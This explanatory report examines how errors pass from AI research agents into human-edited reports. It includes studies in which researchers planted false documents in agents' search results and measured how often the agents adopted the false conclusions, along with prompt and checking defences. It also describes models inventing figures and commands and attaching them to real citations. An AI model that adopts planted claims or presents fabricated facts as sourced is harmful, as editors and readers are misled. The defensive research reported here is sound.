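# How errors spread when AI gathers the evidence and people edit the conclusions

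## The division of work and the kinds of error

Teams that produce long reports have traditionally had some people gather the evidence and others decide what it shows. In journalism, intelligence analysis and the reviewing of scientific literature, AI models now do part of the gathering. A model searches for sources, pulls out facts and quotations and often writes a first draft, and a person then adjusts the emphasis, wording and conclusions. This saves time, but a mistake made while gathering evidence reaches the editor as a finished sentence, usually with a link that the editor may have no particular reason to open.

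### From question to publication

The work has seven steps. Someone poses a question, a search produces a list of candidate sources, and selection cuts the list to the sources worth opening. Extraction copies facts, figures and quotations from those sources into notes, and synthesis turns the notes into a draft with citations. A person edits the draft, and an outlet, agency or journal publishes it. The sources, extracts and notes behind the draft make up the evidence file. A claim is one statement in the draft that can be true or false and that a source could support.

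A deep research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources and writes a cited report with little human input, so it can do all the work between a person's question and a person's edits. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, an ordinary model generates an answer in seconds, while the agent plans, searches many sources, repeats the search and delivers its report after some minutes. Repeated searching defines these agents. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the use of AI in research, describes a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising, and contrasts it with systems that retrieve documents in a single pass. An agent's first results, good or bad, therefore shape its later searches. *DRACO* (2026), by researchers at Perplexity, a company that sells such an agent, states that this design enables a system to verify claims and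 resolve conflicting evidence. However, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, examined about 1,000 reports by that year's agents and found that they interpreted their tasks well but were weak at integrating and verifying evidence.

What passes from step to step is thinner than "reads sources" may suggest. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe a minimal agent with two tools. The search tool returns a ranked list in which each entry holds a title, a web address and a snippet of text. The fetch tool returns the content of one page. Selection, for this agent, consists of choosing which addresses to fetch, so a source that it leaves unopened contributes a snippet at most. The results accumulate in an evidence pool $D$, and from that pool and the question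 $q$ the agent writes the report $r$:

$$r = f_\theta(q, D)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers it acquired in training. The formula is only shorthand, but it shows that a statement in a report can come from the question, the pool or $\theta$. If a fact is in neither the question nor the pool, either the report lacks it or the model supplies it from $\theta$, which amounts to an unreliable memory of its training text. Yu and colleagues call the second outcome "synthesis hallucination". It commonly happens when the user asks for an elaborate structure and the agent finds nothing to put in one part of it.

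Larger systems split the loop among several models, and then the model that writes the report may never handle a source at all. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, took apart three open-source systems and compared the flow of information to a game of telephone. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, a search service reduces web pages to snippets and short summaries. A "researcher" model turns those into notes with citations. An "orchestrator" model then assembles the notes into the report; it also receives a plan and a list of sources, but not the pages themselves. A sentence in the finished report is therefore a rewording of a note about an extract, and its citation had to survive the same journey. (The version that they tested used GPT-5.2, then a leading model, as the orchestrator and a much smaller model for the notes, so the weaker model did most of the work closest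 to the evidence.)

The editor normally sees the end of this chain. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a user can revise the research plan beforehand and interrupt the run, and then gets a report with citations, a list of the sources used and an activity history. A colleague who edits the exported Word or PDF file probably has only the text and its citations, because the history appears only in the on-screen view. Neither person normally gets the exact passage behind each claim, or a list of the sources the agent passed over and why. Readers of the published version often see even less, because many outlets print few of the links.

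### Framing edits and verification

An editor can do two quite different things to a draft. A framing edit changes emphasis, order, wording or conclusion without going back to the sources. Verification compares a claim with its source, or with the world, to see whether it holds. An invented example may help. Suppose that an agent delivers this paragraph about a bus trial in a town called Ellersby:

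> An official evaluation found that free fares raised bus ridership in Ellersby by 30%. The town's transport director called the result "encouraging". The trial lasted six months.

The editor finds this flat and a little credulous. She moves the limitation to the front, softens the verb and adds a conclusion:

> Free fares appear to have raised bus ridership in Ellersby by 30% in a trial of only six months. The town's transport director called the result "encouraging", but it is too early to say whether the new passengers will stay.

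The second version is better prose and sounds more careful. When she opens the evaluation, she finds that the 30% rise was on three routes where the town had also doubled the number of buses. On the other routes, where only the fare changed, ridership rose by 4%.

Neither paragraph contained any sign of this, and rewording could not have revealed it. The framing edit may even have done some harm. It made the text cautious about whether the effect will last, and readers who see that caution will tend to assume that somebody has checked the effect itself.

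Vendors make the same distinction in their advice to customers. OpenAI's training page *Deep research* (2025) recommends using citations to trace claims but still tells users to review the underlying sources, especially before publishing.

### Seven kinds of error

The Ellersby paragraph overstated a finding. Six other kinds of error matter in this process, and the same invented trial can illustrate each.

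| Error | What is wrong | Example | Sign in the draft alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The cited work does not exist | The draft cites "Marlow (2024), *Fares and Ridership*", which nobody wrote | Sometimes, if the reference is incomplete or odd; a well-formed one looks genuine |
| Altered quotation | The words in quotation marks differ from the original | The director said "encouraging"; the draft has "a triumph" | Hardly any, unless the words sound unlike the speaker |
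| Unsupported claim | The cited source exists but does not contain the claim | The draft cites the evaluation for a fall in car traffic, which the evaluators never measured | None |
| Overstated finding | The source gives the finding in a weaker or narrower form | The rise on three routes with extra buses becomes the effect of free fares | Slight: a sweeping statement without conditions may prompt a question |
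| False source reported accurately | The draft matches the source, and the source is wrong | Faulty ticket machines counted some passengers twice, and the draft repeats the evaluators' figure | None, unless the figure is implausible on its face |
| Copies of one source counted as several | Citations that look independent share one origin | "Three reports confirm the rise", but all three are news stories that repeat the evaluation | Sometimes: the same figure or phrase recurs with each citation |
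| Omission | Relevant evidence is missing from the evidence file or the draft | A similar trial in the next town found no rise, and the draft leaves it out | None, except to a reader who already knows of the missing evidence |

The difference between an unsupported claim and an overstated finding is a matter of degree. It seems best to keep "overstated" for cases where the source does address the point, because an editor can then correct the finding by restoring the conditions stated in the source. If the claim is unsupported, the editor has to find a different source or delete it.

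An unsupported claim can also be true, which makes it harder to notice. Hirsch and colleagues traced one through AI-Q. The researcher model noted that large public pension investors hold roughly 6 to 7% of their assets in infrastructure, and cited an OECD report. The figures appeared in other documents available to the model, but the OECD report did not support them. The orchestrator then repeated both the figures and the citation. Anyone editing that sentence would have seen a precise number and a link to a respected organisation, both of which usually reassure editors.

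An editor who compared every sentence with its cited source would find the invented sources, altered quotations, unsupported claims and overstated findings. She could still publish the double-counted passengers, because her text would match the evaluation, and the line about three confirming reports, because each report does contain the figure. To catch these errors, she would have to check the evaluation's passenger count against other evidence and trace the figure in the news stories back to its origin.

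Omission is worse still because it leaves no claim to check. It can happen at almost any step. A search may miss the source, which lowers search recall (the share of all relevant sources that a search found and kept) from the start. Selection may discard it. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, a tutorial on pooling the results of medical studies, reports that AI-assisted screening keeps 87.8 to 95.8% of eligible studies, and the lower figure means losing about one study in eight. Extraction may skip an outcome that the study reported. Yu and colleagues also found cases at later steps where an agent retrieved the relevant evidence but failed to use it, or met conflicting sources and went with the one it saw first. These failures have different causes and need different repairs, but none of them is visible in a finished draft.

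### How much of the gathering AI does

There are many figures on AI adoption, but few isolate the gathering of evidence. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) summarises a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, a public relations company. Only 21% said they use no AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier, and 43% named "research and fact-checking" as a use, a category that combines gathering with verification. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms*, an earlier survey of 1,004 British journalists, separated the two. The Reuters Institute reports that 22% used AI at least monthly for story research and 12% for fact-checking, verification or assessing sources. The two surveys' questions and samples differ too much to treat the gap between their results as a trend.

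Newsrooms rarely hand over a whole task to AI, at least officially. Mayhew (2026), in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, reports on 448 respondents in 86 countries, most of them senior editors or executives. Transcription and translation were the most common use of AI, at 78%. Autonomous agents were also most common in that work, but only 10% used them for it. Senior editors may not know everything their reporters do with a chatbot, so the true figure could be higher. Routine production also dominates the Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, a catalogue of 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. A smaller group of projects analyses documents, monitors public meetings or assists investigations.

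The public evidence on how intelligence agencies use AI is mostly what officials choose to say. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) covers an April 9 speech by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director. He said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The planned AI "coworkers" would flag trends for analysts and compare drafts with the agency's standards. They would also "help draft key judgments", so AI would help write the conclusions as well as gather the evidence. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, Ellis added that analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite what AI gives them.

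Tools for literature reviews now cover most of the process. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes automation at stages from searching and screening to data extraction and analysis. Use of these tools in published work looks more modest. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 systematic reviews (reviews that follow a set method for finding and judging every relevant study) whose authors had declared the use of AI or other automation tools. In 92% of them, the authors reported using the tools only for writing up, such as proofreading or smoothing the language. This probably understates how often AI is used to gather evidence, because the sample dates from a search in May 2025 and contains only reviews with a dedicated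 AI statement. A team that screened studies with AI may well have mentioned it in the methods section instead.

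## How false, one-sided and repeated sources enter the evidence

Several kinds of error can be present in the sources before an agent copies anything from them. A search tool does little to keep them out, because it ranks documents by relevance. In dense retrieval, a common method, an embedding model turns the query $q$ and each document $d$ into lists of numbers, $v_q$ and $v_d$, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The tool returns the documents with the highest scores:

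$$s(q,d)=\frac{v_q\cdot v_d}{\lVert v_q\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

A document scores well if its subject matches the query, whether or not it is true. Keyword search, which counts shared words, has the same limitation. Web search engines also count links from other pages, but link counts are closer to a measure of popularity than of accuracy.

The agent therefore has to judge sources as it picks them, and early agents did this badly. Willison, a software developer, quotes on his weblog Anthropic's 2025 account of how it built its research system. Human testers noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search results) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which helped.

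Such guidance probably helps less when a false page looks respectable and gives a direct answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a test with 100 questions whose answers an agent has to work out from ordinary records. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To answer it, the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate entries and delivery logs. The researchers ran every question twice, once with the records alone and once with an added short document that directly stated a wrong answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5, which had both scored above 80%, fell to 1%.

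The true records were still available. In a closer look at GPT-5.4, the agent retrieved at least one of them for each of the 100 questions, but it made 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1 and found a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45. It seems that the agent often stopped searching early because it had found a ready-made answer.

### What one false document does to a report

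Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied the same weakness in open-ended tasks that require a long report. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, an existing test set, and had a model invent one specific false conclusion for each. One task was to explain how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that the chemistry program Gaussian had a new keyword that solves the problem, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already used by 92% of the relevant research groups.

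The model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, in four styles (scientific paper, news article, blog and social media post) and under the names of invented institutions of high, medium or low authority. Five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Manual screening left 5,933 documents. The researchers also checked each of the 100 conclusions against authoritative sources to confirm that it was false.

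They inserted these documents into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, running each with three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro). They also tested Gemini Deep Research, but they could not alter its search results, so they gave it the documents as local files and left its web search on. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. A model graded the reports, and its grades matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

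Without planted documents, none of the open agents' reports adopted the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% did.

| Condition | Open agents, mean adoption | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| One, three or five documents | 54.7%, 61.0%, 58.3% | 27%, 54%, 50–56% |
| High, medium or low authority | 61.0%, 57.7%, 46.2% | 54%, 46%, 8% |
| Paper, blog, news article or post | 61.0%, 53.0%, 44.0%, 37.5% | 54%, 41%, 34%, 28% |
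| Front of the results, spread out, or back | 66.2%, 65.5%, 64.5% | – |
| In the first search, in later searches, or just before writing | 40.5%, 44.2%, 85.5% | – |

Timing made the largest difference for the open agents. Later evidence can displace a false claim from the first search, but the agent reads nothing more after a document that arrives just before it writes. The comparison with the middle condition (44.2%) is less clean, because a document appeared there only if it matched one of the agent's queries, while in the late condition the researchers added it to the last list of results regardless. If the timing effect holds for other agents, a source from the final search deserves the closest check.

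A document's position within a single list of results hardly mattered, but it still has to rank high enough to get onto the list.

Style had a stronger effect than authority in the open agents. Adoption differed by 23.5 percentage points between papers and posts, compared with 14.8 points between high and low authority. This is discouraging, because anyone with a language model can produce an abstract and a methods section. Gemini Deep Research adopted far less from low-authority institutions, so some systems seem to discount obscure publishers. However, the experiment represented institutions only by name, and a false document can use the name of a prestigious institution.

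An agent may also look more careful than it is. Zhu and colleagues split the adoption rate into two factors:

$$\text{adoption}=\text{reach}\times\text{adoption after exposure}$$

Reach is the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved at least one planted document. With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker had a reach of 72% and adopted the planted conclusion in 76.4% of those cases, or 55% of all tasks. DeerFlow, using the same model, had a reach of 94% and adopted the conclusion in 80.9% of those cases, or 76% of all tasks. Most of WebThinker's advantage with this model came from its searches missing the planted documents. With Qwen3.5-397B, both agents found the documents almost every time, and they differed in how often they then adopted the conclusion, which was 51.0% of exposed cases for WebThinker and 61.9% for DeerFlow.

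These figures describe what agents do once a false document is within easy reach. They don't measure how often agents go wrong on the open web, because the researchers planted the documents, wrote them to fit the task and put the false conclusion in the search snippet. Such errors also occur outside closed tests, at least when someone sets out to cause them. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* covers an invented skin condition, "bixonimania", that several popular chatbots presented to users as a possible diagnosis.

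### Two defences and a puzzle

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. In the first, they added a prompt to the user's question that began "Treat retrieved information as unverified until it is supported by reliable evidence". They used it to instruct DeerFlow to support every claim that affects the conclusion with a primary source or with independent reliable ones. In the second, another agent searched for evidence for each claim in the finished report, and corrected, qualified or removed what it could not support.

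Without a defence, adoption ranged from 60 to 76%, depending on the model. The prompt reduced it to 37–57%, the checking agent to 20–58%, and the two together to 15–62%. The 62% was for Intern-S1-Pro, which did better with either defence alone. Zhu and colleagues think this is probably because the checking agent searched the same polluted collection, found the planted documents again and accepted them.

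Prompts also helped only partly in *DRNOISE*. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions that explicitly distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 and 64, but writing them requires knowing in advance what form the false document will take.

This is puzzling because the models could recognise the documents as false. Five models had unanimously classified every document as misleading, and three of those five ran the open agents. Part of the explanation must be that the tasks differed. As verifiers, the models received one document and a question about its truth, whereas as researchers they received a question about catalysts and a page of search results, and the ordinary workflow did not require them to judge each document. The verifiers could also search the ordinary web, which did not contain the planted documents.

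Incomplete evidence also plays a part. *DRNOISE* gave GPT-5.4 all the records for each question at once, along with the false summary, and the model answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. It could weigh the summary against the records when it had them all, but as an agent it usually stopped before it had collected them.

Even a correct verdict does not guarantee that a model will act on it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials with twelve models. In separate trials on the same problems, they measured whether a model could find the right answer, whether it could judge an answer supplied to it, and whether it would adopt that answer. A simple example is $4\times28+15$, which is 127, with a calculator that reports 137. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when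 asked to check them. The researchers could also find a trace of the verdict inside the Llama model, but altering it left the answer practically unchanged. (In another model, Gemma, the same kind of change did move the answer.)

These were mathematical and scientific problems, so applying the result to web research is an inference. The result suggests that asking a model whether a source is reliable protects a report only if sources judged unreliable are then removed.

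### Five articles from one press release

Suppose the transport department in Ellersby, the invented town with the free bus trial, issues a press release about a 30% rise in ridership, and five newspapers print it. The figure still has only one source, but an agent may attach all five links to it, and an editor will probably find that reassuring. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) contains a useful test, which is tracing each citation to its "evidence root", the interview, experiment, measurement or dataset that produced the information. The five articles share one root, and a sixth article that summarised them would not add another.

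Bayes' rule shows how much confidence the editor wrongly gains. Let $H$ be the claim and $E_1,\dots,E_n$ the articles that report it. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i\mid E_1,\dots,E_{i-1},H)}{P(E_i\mid E_1,\dots,E_{i-1},\neg H)}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after reading the articles, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before reading them. Each remaining fraction is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an article is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the articles already counted.

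Suppose an editor gives a claim a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and a newspaper is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true than if it is false. One article raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If five newspapers had each investigated separately, with independent errors, the odds would be $3^5=243$ to 4, or 98.4%. But newspapers that reprint a press release would have printed the same thing whether or not it was true, so the four articles after the first don't change the odds, and the probability stays at 43%. Treating the copies as independent wrongly multiplies the odds by 81.

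Many real cases lie in between. One of the newspapers might have telephoned a bus company, for instance. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$. In that case $k$ sources are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, and no number of such sources is ever worth more than two. For yes-or-no claims, Shao and colleagues calculated exact weights for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Their weights imply that, from even odds, three agreeing reports from one source justify a confidence of 86% if the reports err independently. The figure drops to 74% at a dependence of 0.3, to 69% at 0.6 and to 65% for pure copies, the same as for one report.

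Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies and linked 18.9% of them to an article at another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 came from news agencies, 40 from papers with the same owner, 22 from syndication and 8 from press releases. Another 27 were false matches, mostly shared boilerplate. The true share of dependent articles is probably higher, because the article sample left out many of the matching articles and the detector misses reworded copies. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Now that AI can rewrite articles with almost no effort, different wording is poor evidence of independent reporting.

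Metales and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For Llama 3.2, which is even smaller, acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. Acceptance by both models fell again with ten copies, so it did not simply increase with the number of reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different problem, accepting 93% of the claims after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to identical copies, accepting 64% after one report and 76% after three, but it accepted every claim after three differently worded reports. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

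A note that the three identical reports were reprints of one wire story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero but barely changed that of the two small models. Shao and colleagues found that telling newer models to count each source once can make their estimates worse. If several reports come from one source but err independently, the second and third add information, and the instruction discards it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in that situation. Their probability estimates had been nearly exact without it, but were off by about 21 percentage points (root mean square) with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies. The right instruction depends on how the reports are related, which an evidence file that holds only links does not show.

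The documents planted in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were this kind of false corroboration, since all those for a given task were based on a single invented conclusion. Extra documents made little difference to the open agents, which often adopted the conclusion after just one. For Gemini Deep Research, going from one document to three doubled the adoption rate.

### How published errors return as sources

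Scientific papers can produce the same effect more slowly, through citations. The best-known account is *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009). Greenberg studied the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is abnormally present in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected every English-language paper in the PubMed index that addressed the claim, 242 in all, and mapped the 675 citations among them.

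Four papers with experimental data supported the claim, and six others contained data that weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to these data. All of them came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same results. The six critical papers received 6%, although three of them, by independent laboratories, had found no affected fibres in 28 of 35 patients. Nobody had rebutted the critical data, but later papers left them out.

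The next mechanism, which Greenberg called amplification, occurs when papers with no data of their own repeat a claim. In the case he studied, 95% of the citation chains supporting the claim ran through four review articles by the same research group. A reader who found the claim in dozens of papers was therefore mostly seeing the output of one group.

The claims also changed along the way. One paper had proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this point about timing, nine led to papers that contained nothing about timing at all. In another case, researchers had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, and three later papers cited the result as confirmation. (Greenberg did not prove the claim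 false. He showed that its standing did not come from a fair reading of the data.)

The study predates AI research tools, but it bears directly on them. Greenberg measured authority with a method of the kind that search engines use to rank web pages, and the ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim. An agent that starts from the most cited papers, or that follows references from one paper to the next, would probably collect one-sided evidence without making any error of its own. (The next section covers DeepTRACE, an audit that looked at one-sidedness in finished answers, and a later one explains how to estimate what a search missed.)

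*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces one set of claims about food and another about water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It follows each chain of citations to its end and counts the chains that stop at a document that either gives no source for the claim or doesn't make it at all. An editor who clicks on one link sees only the first step of such a chain.

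Errors in AI-assisted work can become evidence in later AI searches. If a draft overstates a finding and an outlet publishes it, a later agent can retrieve the article. The article is likely to match that agent's query better than the original evaluation does, because it is shorter and gives the answer directly. A reference to a nonexistent work could spread in the same way. Once a few published documents cite the work, a search for its title will find them, and their agreement will look like evidence that the work is real.

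### AI-written pages and retracted papers

AI tools already often cite pages written by AI. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to the search-enabled versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could extract text from 19,154 of the cited pages, and an AI-text detector classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

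The true share may well be higher, because the detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts in a test but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. An AI-written page can still be accurate, and the audit did not measure how many were wrong. The main difficulty for the evidence file is that such a page usually has no evidence root of its own. Its text is reworded from other pages, and text comparison will probably fail to link it to them. Blocking a few bad sites would not help much, since 97% of the AI-generated sources came from outside the 25 most cited domains.

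A retraction warns readers about a problem in a paper, but AI training data often includes the paper without the warning. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training AI, contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction, so a model trained on it would learn their findings without learning that they were retracted.

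Models do poorly at identifying retracted papers from memory. According to *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three leading open-weight models, run without web access, could rarely identify retracted articles, even high-profile ones. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) summarises two tests from 2025 with similar results. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and never mentioned the retractions or other concerns. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. These models are now old, and an agent with web access can look up a paper's status if its instructions or design make it do so.

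Retracted papers are easy to identify when the agent cites them directly. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, marked 392 as retracted. Retracted work is harder to catch when the agent cites another paper that relies on it. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, examined 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 and found that 2.1%, or roughly 220,000, cited a paper that was already retracted. Some of them may cite the retracted work only to criticise it. But if a paper relies on retracted work and has not itself been retracted, checking that paper's status will not reveal the problem.

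## How claims and citations change between source and draft

A draft can contain a wrong sentence even when the agent found a sound, current source, because several models may reword the text before it reaches the draft. The table follows one fact from the invented evaluation of Ellersby's free buses to a final report.

| Step | Text at this step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Ridership rose by 30% on the three routes where the town also doubled the number of buses, and by 4% on the others. | – |
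| Snippet | Ridership rose by 30% on the three routes … | The excerpt stops before the extra buses and the 4%. |
| Note, citing the evaluation | Free fares raised ridership by 30% on three routes and cost £2 million. | The model adds a cause. It also adds a cost from a newspaper article that it does not cite. |
| Section, citing the evaluation | Free fares raised ridership by 30% at a cost of £2 million. | The limit to three routes is gone. |
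| Final report, no citation | Free fares are an affordable way to raise ridership by almost a third. | The citation is gone, and "affordable" comes from no source. |

If each model works only from the previous model's output, even a careful final model can't restore the 4%, because the snippet left it out.

Hirsch and colleagues published real examples of such chains from Nvidia's AI-Q. One concerned a new US Space Force office for cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. A search service summarised several pages about the office and added that it would share tracking data with NASA and feed the data into joint databases. None of the pages contained that commitment. The researcher model repeated the claim about databases and attached the addresses of two real articles. The orchestrator, which writes the final report, softened the claim to "plans" and attached a third address.

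In another chain, the researcher model invented a procedure for resizing a Google Cloud computing cluster on a schedule, including command-line options, and cited Google's real documentation for it. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about schedules and kept the citation. Anyone who typed the invented commands would probably have found the error immediately, but the vaguer sentence gives readers very little to test.

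### Finding the step that introduced an error

Most evaluations of research agents report citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. A low score shows that a report has a problem but not which model caused it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore checked each model's output against the material it had received. Under this test, a model that accurately repeats a false note passes, and the error counts against the model that wrote the note.

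For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) goes through four checks and stops at the first failure:

1. It copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If these passages together do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
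3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If these do not support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations.

Excerpts copied word for word from a page can be checked more simply, by asking whether the full page supports what the excerpt says on its own.

| Error type | Example from AI-Q |
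|---|---|
| Hallucination | Two parts of a sentence about what Japanese consumers would pay for food safety appeared nowhere in the orchestrator's input. |
| Uncited input reliance | The orchestrator repeated a remark about how investment models show their reasoning, from a note with no citation for it. |
| Uncited output | A note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter. The orchestrator kept the statement and dropped the letter. |
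| Insufficient citations | A note cited PwC's press release for a $1 billion investment in AI and added that this was 0.5% of annual fee income. The percentage came from other pages, which the note did not cite. |

In the last three types, something in the model's input supported the statement, so the error is in how the statement is traced to its source and is only weak evidence about whether it is true. Even "hallucination" here means only that the input did not fully support the sentence. In the Japanese example, some of the unsupported points did appear on the cited page, which suggests that they came from the model's training. An editor still has to check all these sentences, because the draft alone doesn't show whether an uncited statement is true.

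Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to three systems on 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench, sampling up to ten sentences per role and task. AI-Q paired GPT-5.2 with Nemotron Nano 30B, which wrote the notes. MS-Agent used GPT-5 as orchestrator, GPT-5 mini for notes and chapter drafts, and GPT-5 nano for page summaries. TrajectoryKit used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything.

| Output with a mistake | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
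|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from a single page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of a single page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several search results | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The sharpest contrast is between outputs based on one page and outputs based on several. A summary of one page has only one source, so the model can't attach a fact to the wrong one. When a model combines five pages into a note, it has to track which page each fact came from, and the models often failed to do this. Some of the gap between 3.8% and 70.8% comes from the tests, however, because an excerpt can fail in only one way and a note can fail in four.

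Hallucinations were a more serious problem in AI-Q's notes than missing links. They made up 79% of the notes' mistakes, so more than half of all the sampled sentences in the notes contained something that the input did not support. They made up 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes. In MS-Agent, hallucinations made up 92% of the mistakes in the notes and none of the orchestrator's. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the difference reflects the stronger models at the end of the chain. TrajectoryKit fits that explanation, since most of its mistakes were hallucinations at every step. The researchers did not test the explanation directly by running the same system with the same model in every role.

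### Where the errors in the final report began

Many notes never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from the finished reports. For each sentence whose citations failed to support it, they tested the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator had not introduced an error, they tested the model that had written the supporting passages, and continued back until they found an error or reached the original page.

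In AI-Q, 200 errors (84.7%) began at the orchestrator and 35 (14.8%) at the researcher. The researcher's share is small even though its notes were the worst, partly because the orchestrator used only part of what it received. The share is also probably too low, because errors are traced only to the first component found at fault. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator's error counts. An editor who restores a missing citation in such a case should still open the source.

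Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. For MS-Agent, about 11% were hallucinations. Some of its reports cited internal codes for the system's own notes, which mean nothing to a reader even when the note has a good source. Its low recall therefore does not imply that most of its statements were false. TrajectoryKit's recall is much more worrying, because 95% of its errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented precise statistics to sources that did not contain them, yet the system was competitive with MS-Agent on a general measure of report quality.

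Yu and colleagues found a similarly wide spread when they examined the full logs of two other systems on 100 tasks each. Claims with weak or no support in the retrieved evidence appeared in 25 reports by Open Deep Research (running on GPT-5) and 80 by Step-Deep-Research (running on Step-3.5-Flash). Open Deep Research more often lost track of the user's instructions, in 51 reports against 7. A team should not assume that a new agent will fail in the same ways as the last one.

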